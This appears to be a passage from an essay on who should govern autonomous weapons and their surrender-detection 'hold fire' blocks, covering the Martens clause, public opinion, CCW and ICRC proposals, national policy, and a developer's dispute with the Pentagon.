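Public opinion might have legal force through the Martens clause, which invokes "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed it at a peace conference in The Hague in 1899. The great powers and the smaller states were deadlocked over how much authority an occupying army should have, and the clause let them sign a treaty without settling the question.

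Lawyers still disagree about what the Martens Clause does. The United States favors the narrowest reading, that the clause only reminds states that customary law applies where no treaty does. Under the broadest reading, offending humanity or the public conscience is enough to make a weapon unlawful. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, that humanity and public conscience should guide the interpretation of unclear rules.

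Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that fully autonomous weapons fail both of the clause's tests. It thinks they would violate the principles of humanity because machines lack compassion and judgment and can't respect human dignity. As evidence of public conscience, it cites opinion polls, government statements, and open letters from scientists, religious leaders and Nobel Peace Prize winners. It admits that polls alone aren't enough, because the wording can influence the answers and people may answer without thinking about morality. It considers experts' statements a better guide, since experts have often thought about the subject for longer. But an open letter records only the people who agree with it, so even thousands of signatures can't show what share of experts would have refused to sign.

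Human Rights Watch also points to blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 after campaigners and the Red Cross appealed to public conscience. This is a good precedent for a treaty but weaker support for the broadest reading of the clause, because the appeal worked by persuading states to write a new rule.

Horowitz thought it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience, because support rose so easily in his experiment. Carpenter replied in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz had given people reasons to like the weapons and none to dislike them. In her view, conscience holds people back when something looks useful, so an experiment that stresses usefulness measures when people will set their conscience aside. She compared this to asking people about torture after telling them that it works.

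Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, answers that he wasn't trying to measure conscience. Some of his participants had read that autonomous weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He adds that most people know so little about the subject that their unprompted answers may not reflect real opinions, and that people who dislike all weapons will oppose autonomous ones whether or not autonomy bothers them.

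Carpenter was right that Horowitz had tested mainly military advantages. Her reply works less well against the later experiments, in which people changed their minds to protect foreign civilians. She herself calls protecting civilians a moral argument, so those people were presumably following their consciences too.

The clause offers little basis for objecting to a weapon whose only autonomous choice is to hold fire. It exists to protect people in war, and blocking a shot gives more protection to the person in the drone's path, though someone may have to show that mistaken blocks don't put others in greater danger.

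### What "public conscience" is evidence of

If public conscience means whatever people think now, polls measure it directly, but someone has to decide which poll counts. Among Americans in the same month, support for the autonomous drone was 7% or about 61%, depending on one fact about its error rate. A week's news could also change whether a weapon is lawful.

Public conscience could instead mean what people would think after learning the facts and hearing the arguments. This reading suits the word "conscience" better, since we don't usually treat a person's first reaction as their considered moral view. Under it, today's polls are weak evidence, because many respondents are guessing about how often the weapons make mistakes.

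A skeptic would say that neither kind of opinion is evidence about right and wrong. Large majorities have accepted slavery, and if killing by machine wrongs the victim, it would do so even if everyone approved. That seems correct for most of the dignity arguments, but Sparrow's depends on what most people regard as contemptuous. The finding that 71% of Americans saw no difference in dignity is a problem for him, at least in the United States. He could reply that these Americans may find both drones undignified, or that the opinions of the people under attack matter more.

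The skeptic's argument doesn't rule out another reason to listen to the public. Citizens pay for the weapons, and the army kills in their name, so they have some claim to a say even when they are wrong. But their discomfort alone is a poor reason to reject a weapon that would save other people's lives.

### What a citizens' assembly could add

In a citizens' assembly, organizers choose perhaps 100 people by lottery so that they roughly resemble the population. The members spend several weekends questioning experts and discussing what they hear, then vote on recommendations. A poll, by contrast, takes a few minutes and mostly records what people already thought.

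A citizens' assembly could vote separately on whether an autonomous weapon may decide to hold fire and whether it may also decide to attack. Members could weigh failures to stop rocket crews against wrongful attacks, and revise their answer if they dislike the level of certainty it would require before an attack. They would also have to give each other reasons, which would help to distinguish predictions about accuracy from objections on principle.

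They would also have time to notice loaded descriptions. *How to Engage the Public* (2015) warns that emotional priming and descriptions that make robots seem human can bias people's answers. If an expert said that a drone "shows mercy", somebody could ask what the software does.

But organizers can steer an assembly by choosing which experts speak, much as a pollster can steer a poll by choosing the wording. Supporters and opponents of the weapons should therefore each pick some of the experts. Holding two assemblies with different organizers, and surveying a similar group of people who attend neither, would be better still. If opinion shifts in the same direction in both assemblies but not in the other group, deliberation is the most likely cause. A close vote would still be weak evidence about the whole country, since with 100 members the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

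The choice of country also matters. An assembly in London could show what informed British people think their army should do, but few of its members would ever have to surrender to a drone. Organizers could hold parallel assemblies in places that have been under drone attack and include former soldiers from those wars. Their members might weigh a missed surrender, or a rocket crew that gets away, differently than Londoners would.

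## Who should have the authority to decide

A citizens' assembly can only advise. Somebody else has to decide whether a drone may turn away from a driver with raised hands, and whether it may pick targets of its own. The candidates are states acting together, single states, the companies that make the software, and the people who use the weapons or live underneath them. Four tests help in judging whether any of them has the standing to decide:

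- Legal power: whether the law lets it make a decision that others have to follow.
- Competence: whether it understands the weapon, and the places where armies will use it, well enough to predict what the decision will do.
- Accountability: whether anybody can demand an explanation afterward and make a bad decision costly.
- Consent: whether the people who might die because of the decision have agreed to it, or at least would.

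Someone considered for this authority can meet one requirement and fail another. A defense minister may have full legal power to approve a drone without knowing how often it fails to recognize a surrender, while the engineer who knows that rate has no authority over the army.

Consent is the hardest test to apply, partly because who is put at risk depends on how the question is read. If a drone can only choose to hold fire, it newly endangers mostly the commander's own troops and the people in the towns they defend, who may die when it spares a rocket crew by mistake. If it can also choose to fire, it also endangers anyone it might take for a target.

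Nobody can poll the enemy during a war, so one substitute is to ask whether a person would accept the rule if he had an equal chance of being anybody on either side. Suppose a block would save ten people on the enemy's side over a year but lead to six deaths in the army's own towns. People in those towns might well vote against it, but someone who could turn out to be anybody should accept it, since four fewer people would die. But this agreement is only imaginary, and it doesn't settle whether the block is fair to the six who would die.

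### States acting together

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. A protocol binds only the states that join it. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Even if each state had a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, a proposal would pass 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸).

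A state that dislikes a protocol can stay out of it and not be bound. Under the consensus rule, it can also stop the other 127 states from adopting the protocol within the CCW.

In September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, a group of government experts agreed on a set of "elements" for a possible instrument. The group's chair presented the result at a preparatory meeting, which is recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions. It considered existing humanitarian law sufficient, wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, and claimed that autonomous weapons had big advantages under that law. Austria complained that a few delegations had pushed through fundamental changes at the last minute, and argued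 that more discussion without negotiation would settle nothing. The UK wanted a next step that could win broad support and China wanted one that was "mutually acceptable", but neither asked for a treaty.

China has supported a ban in the past, but only on a narrow category of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper, China called these weapons unacceptable if they were lethal, worked without any human intervention, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately and changed their own behavior through learning. A weapon apparently had to have all five features, so a drone with an off switch would not be banned, and one that never learned anything after launch might not be either.

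The review conference ended in Geneva on November 21. According to the legal news site Jurist, the parties gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding. The United States favored voluntary norms and, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026), had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Russia raised procedural objections, and *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026) attributes the softened result to Russian opposition.

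The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have to write an actual instrument by a fixed date, but the same governments will still be able to block it in 2028.

European governments disagree about how to regulate autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium and Ireland led the push for a binding protocol, along with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. In 2022, France, Germany and five other European states proposed outlawing autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating the rest. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey told the experts that their work should never become the basis for a binding instrument. Lex International,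 a philanthropic group that funds work on the issue, counts the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

Fewer states support action on autonomous weapons when it requires a stronger commitment. Support for resolutions on these weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly has hardly changed. The committee voted 161 to 3 for one in 2024 (Klare, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*) and 156 to 5 in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), and 163 states backed one in October 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). But during the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. In August,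 it had counted just over 70 that said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, barely half of its members.

General Assembly resolutions on weapons don't bind anyone, but the Assembly could start treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. States also went outside the CCW to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined none of these three treaties. The states with the most powerful militaries would probably not join a treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way, though it might make the weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

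States acting together have less legal power than their formal meetings suggest. They are fairly competent, because the expert group includes lawyers, soldiers and engineers, though ten days of formal meetings a year isn't much for a subject that changes this fast. Their accountability is weak, since a government that blocks a proposal rarely faces consequences at home. They do better on consent than any other candidate, because the countries where wars happen have a vote as well as the countries that build the weapons. But a government's vote is poor evidence of consent from people it is fighting, such as a minority in rebellion.

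### What the Red Cross proposal would permit

The ICRC has written the most detailed proposal for what states should agree on. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restricting the others by type of target, area, duration and scale.

The exact wording of any restriction on autonomous weapons matters for a drone that can only hold fire. Under the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ban on targeting people would cover autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It would also cover any weapon whose target profile, the description that its software compares with what it senses, represents a person. A second clause would restrict all other autonomous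 weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. These weapons could not target a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, because it is a military objective only by use.

Most of the case for the ban concerns people who should be spared. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that a person can go from lawful target to protected within seconds, and that whoever activates the weapon can't know who will trigger it. Gestures are also ambiguous. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, but the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC adds that weapons that target people but can't recognize surrender could break the rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors, particularly if an army uses them in swarms.

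These rules treat four versions of the drone differently:

| What the drone does | Would the ICRC's rules allow it? |
|---|---|
| Attacks one truck that a human chose, and can abort | Yes, because it isn't an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition |
| Picks out any enemy tank in an area without civilians, and can abort | Yes, within limits on time, area and number of attacks |
| Picks out any truck of a civilian model that the enemy uses, and can abort | No, because such a truck isn't military by nature |
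| Picks out enemy soldiers, and spares those who surrender | No, however accurate it is |

The first drone has only the power to hold fire, and the ICRC's proposal would still allow it, because its definition excludes software that merely locks on to a target someone has already chosen. A lawyer could still argue that the definition covers an abort function, because such a function reacts to "the presence" of a person. That reading is strained, because the ICRC makes clear elsewhere that it means a trigger that sets off a strike. States could remove the doubt by banning weapons that *apply force* when a person triggers them.

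The experts' own definition has a less obvious problem. Their chair explained in September that it depends on what a system can do, and that the experts had considered and rejected definitions based on its purpose or primary function. A drone that can hunt trucks by itself might therefore count as autonomous even when an operator sends it against one particular truck. The definition sets apart attacks on a specific target or group of targets that people have chosen, but it isn't obvious how that applies to a drone with both modes. To be sure of staying outside the rules, a manufacturer would have to remove the hunting software instead of switching it off. That could be good, since an army can switch the software back on in seconds and an inspector would see no difference from outside.

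The second drone in the table shows a limit of the proposal. A tank has a crew, so a weapon that selects tanks also selects people to kill, even though its target profile represents only the vehicle. The 1997 mine treaty already distinguishes between people and vehicles, banning mines that a person sets off but not those designed for vehicles. The distinction makes sense if the worry is misidentification, because tanks are easier to recognize than soldiers, who can be mistaken for farmers. But someone who thinks a machine violates human dignity by selecting people to kill has no obvious reason to exempt tank crews.

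The proposal also comes close to requiring some power to stop. A human must be able, as far as feasible, to intervene and deactivate the weapon. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralize itself. Neither provision requires the weapon to detect that someone is surrendering.

States haven't accepted the two clauses. The December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), limited targets to military objectives by nature, but the July 2026 draft dropped that limit and didn't ban targeting people. On December 3, ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) urged states to take up that ban again.

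### What a single state can decide

A government can require its own drones to hold fire without international approval, by writing the requirement into its next contract. It also decides whether to let its weapons choose between firing and holding fire, as long as it can use them within humanitarian law.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and specifies who must approve a weapon. Most weapons that would select their own targets need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Systems that defend ships and bases under human supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The White House's deadline for updating the directive passed in September 2026, so these rules may already have changed. One weakness of the directive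 is that it is internal policy, so a later administration can replace it without a vote in Congress.

Weapons reviews have a firmer basis. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol, but it reviews its weapons too. In the ICRC's view, a state must repeat the review when a modification changes how the weapon works or what it does, including through machine learning. On that view, an army would have to review its drones again if it removed or retrained their surrender detector.

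But reviewers assess whether an army can use the weapon lawfully, not whether it could spare more people, so a drone without a block may pass if its users keep it away from places where it would do unlawful harm. The reviewers usually work for the ministry that wants the weapon, and few governments publish their findings. A parliament could fix part of this by requiring the ministry to report the rates of wrongful attack and mistaken restraint for each autonomous weapon, in secret session if necessary.

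Two governments can also make promises to each other. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026), but no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

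Bessent's version, taken literally, would forbid the drone to spare the driver, because its radio is jammed and no human can be involved in the decision to break off. If launching the drone counts as involvement, the drone may abort the attack, but it may also choose whom to attack. The promise restricts that choice only if a human has to be involved in each attack, and nothing public suggests that the two leaders agreed on that. A useful agreement would name the decision that needs a human, such as selecting a person as a target, and allow machines to break off an attack on their own.

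A single state has clearer legal power to decide than any other candidate, and the best access to trial results and battlefield data. In a democracy, voters and courts can hold it to account, though secrecy makes that difficult. It does badly on consent, because its own citizens have a vote but the driver of the truck and the people in the next village don't.

### A developer's veto

Companies that make AI models have recently tried to set limits themselves. Anthropic sought assurances that the US government wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger national security.

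Two courts have reached conflicting results on the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, two to one. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that on October 13 the company asked all the court's judges to reconsider. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, November 2026) says the September ruling still stood in mid-November. The judges were deciding what the government may do to a supplier, so neither ruling settles who should decide how much autonomy a weapon has.

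Anthropic, too, objects to fully autonomous weapons without claiming that machines must never kill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that the best current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons, but that the weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. Good trials could show that this prediction about performance is wrong or out of date. The objection is to giving a weapon the full choice, so it is no reason to oppose a block that can only stop attacks.

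The best argument for giving developers a veto is that they know better than any general how their model fails, and they may know it months before a ministry has run its own tests. An aircraft manufacturer can similarly say that a plane isn't safe above a certain speed without usurping the air force's authority. A veto can also be the last safeguard if a government wants to do something illegal and has silenced its own lawyers. And a company's employees keep the right to refuse to build something they think is wrong.

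The best argument for the government starts from accountability. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. If one company may forbid uses of its software that it considers immoral, another may forbid uses for worse reasons, such as its investments in the enemy's country. A supplier that can still influence its software after delivery could also interfere with operations during a war. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

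Separating the refusal to sell a product from control over it after the sale resolves much of this conflict. A company needs no public authority to turn down a contract, and the army can then look for another supplier. The company does need authority to restrict soldiers who already depend on its product, and that authority can properly come only from an agreement both sides signed beforehand. A government can fairly reject such terms and buy elsewhere. Punishing the company for proposing them is much harder to defend, because it also discourages other suppliers from disclosing how their software fails.

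The same distinction applies to a manufacturer with a kinder motive. Suppose a company secretly programs its drones to turn away from people with raised hands because it thinks the army would reject the feature. Commanders would then plan attacks without knowing that a drone might abort. The company should offer the feature openly and publish the feature's error rates. If the company feels strongly enough, it should refuse to sell the drone without the feature.

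Even an open veto by a supplier does little by itself, because a rival can usually take the contract. A legislature could apply the limit to every supplier and to the ministry, which would also give the decision to people voters can remove.

### Commanders, soldiers and people in war zones

Commanders have a lot of control over how each weapon is used but little over its design. They are legally responsible for judging whether an attack is lawful, and the ICRC argues that they can't delegate this to a machine. In its view, each strike by an autonomous weapon is an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. At that moment, the commander has to be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and for as long as it runs, will be lawful, and she can't be if she doesn't know its error rate.

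Commanders could have two further powers that match what they know. One is to reject a weapon that arrives without test results from similar terrain. The other is to adjust the block for a mission, but only in the direction of more certainty before an attack. A commander who knows that refugees are on the road should be able to raise the required certainty from 0.95 to 0.99. If she could also lower it to 0.5, the government's minimum would mean nothing. (Who may override an individual abort is a separate choice, which the government has to make before the drone flies.)

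Soldiers run more of the risk but have less say. If a drone spares a machine-gun crew by mistake, that crew may fire on the infantry crossing the field. Soldiers may also have to surrender to an enemy drone one day, so they have reasons to care both about drones that wrongly spare people and about drones that wrongly kill them. They are therefore well suited to discuss how the army should weigh the two errors, at least when the risks are to soldiers. An army could put some of them on the panel that sets the threshold, chosen by lot and with no role in anyone's promotion.

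People in war zones have almost no say in the decision. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026) draws on humanitarian work in the Global South and expects these weapons to do the most harm to people who can neither make them nor defend themselves against them. This is the strongest objection to leaving the decision to the states with the best technology, because the people with the most competence and legal power may never face these weapons themselves.

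A host government can have some influence even during a war. In 2013, after an air strike killed civilians, President Hamid Karzai forbade Afghan forces from calling in foreign air strikes on residential areas. A government that invites an ally's army could similarly refuse to admit weapons with the full choice, or require a block on every drone. This works only where the host government has bargaining power and cares about the people at risk, and it does not help civilians on the enemy's side.

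Before approving a weapon, an army's review panel could hear from people who have lived under drones, including refugees from the other side. They would know things that engineers may not, such as what farmers carry at harvest time and how people in that region show that they are surrendering. Survivors of a wrongful attack also need a body that can hear their complaints and has access to the drone's records. These measures would force officials to answer the people whose lives they are risking, though they would not amount to those people's consent.

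An army should also tell people which gestures its drones recognize. The driver can't use a surrender detector if he doesn't know that it recognizes two raised hands but not a waved shirt. Publishing the list would help anyone who wants to fake a surrender, but raising one's hands is so obvious that they would probably try it anyway.

### Which parts need one global answer

Surrender signals are the clearest case for a common rule. A soldier can't tell which manufacturer built the drone above him, so the same few gestures should work with every drone. States could agree on a short list of gestures and on what a drone does after recognizing one, such as climbing away and not attacking the same group again within a set time. They would also have to agree that a fighter who abuses a gesture commits perfidy even if only a machine saw it.

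Such a standard might pass under the consensus rule. It wouldn't require any state to give up a weapon, and Russia, which claims that autonomous weapons have advantages under humanitarian law, would find it hard to explain why those weapons shouldn't recognize a surrender. Campaigners might object that a standard for surrendering to drones makes it seem normal for drones to hunt people. States could answer this by applying the standard to every armed drone, including those that attack only targets a human has chosen, and by stating that meeting it doesn't make a weapon lawful.

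Any rule on whether machines may select people as targets also needs to cover the major military powers, because an army that doesn't let machines do this may fear losing to one that does. The ICRC says the same fear has prevented the complete elimination of anti-personnel mines, because military powers are reluctant to renounce them before their potential adversaries do. It recommends acting early, as states did when they banned blinding lasers before any army had fielded them. That will be harder here, because autonomous weapons are already in use and a permitted drone may differ from a forbidden one by only a few lines of code. States that want a ban would need some way to check on each other, such as sharing attack records with inspectors after an incident.

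A partial ban would still be of some value. If 98 states renounced weapons that select people as targets, fewer armies would have them and fewer companies would find buyers, even if the United States, Russia and China did not join. But the states that joined might face weapons they had agreed not to use, and would have to decide whether they could defend themselves by other means.

Countries can answer other parts of the question differently. One army may want to be 95% sure of a target and another 99%, provided that both stay above what the law requires. Their soldiers already fight under different rules of engagement. Countries can also differ on who can override an abort and how many drones carry the block. Allies that share drones would need to agree on these settings, or reset them whenever a drone changes hands.
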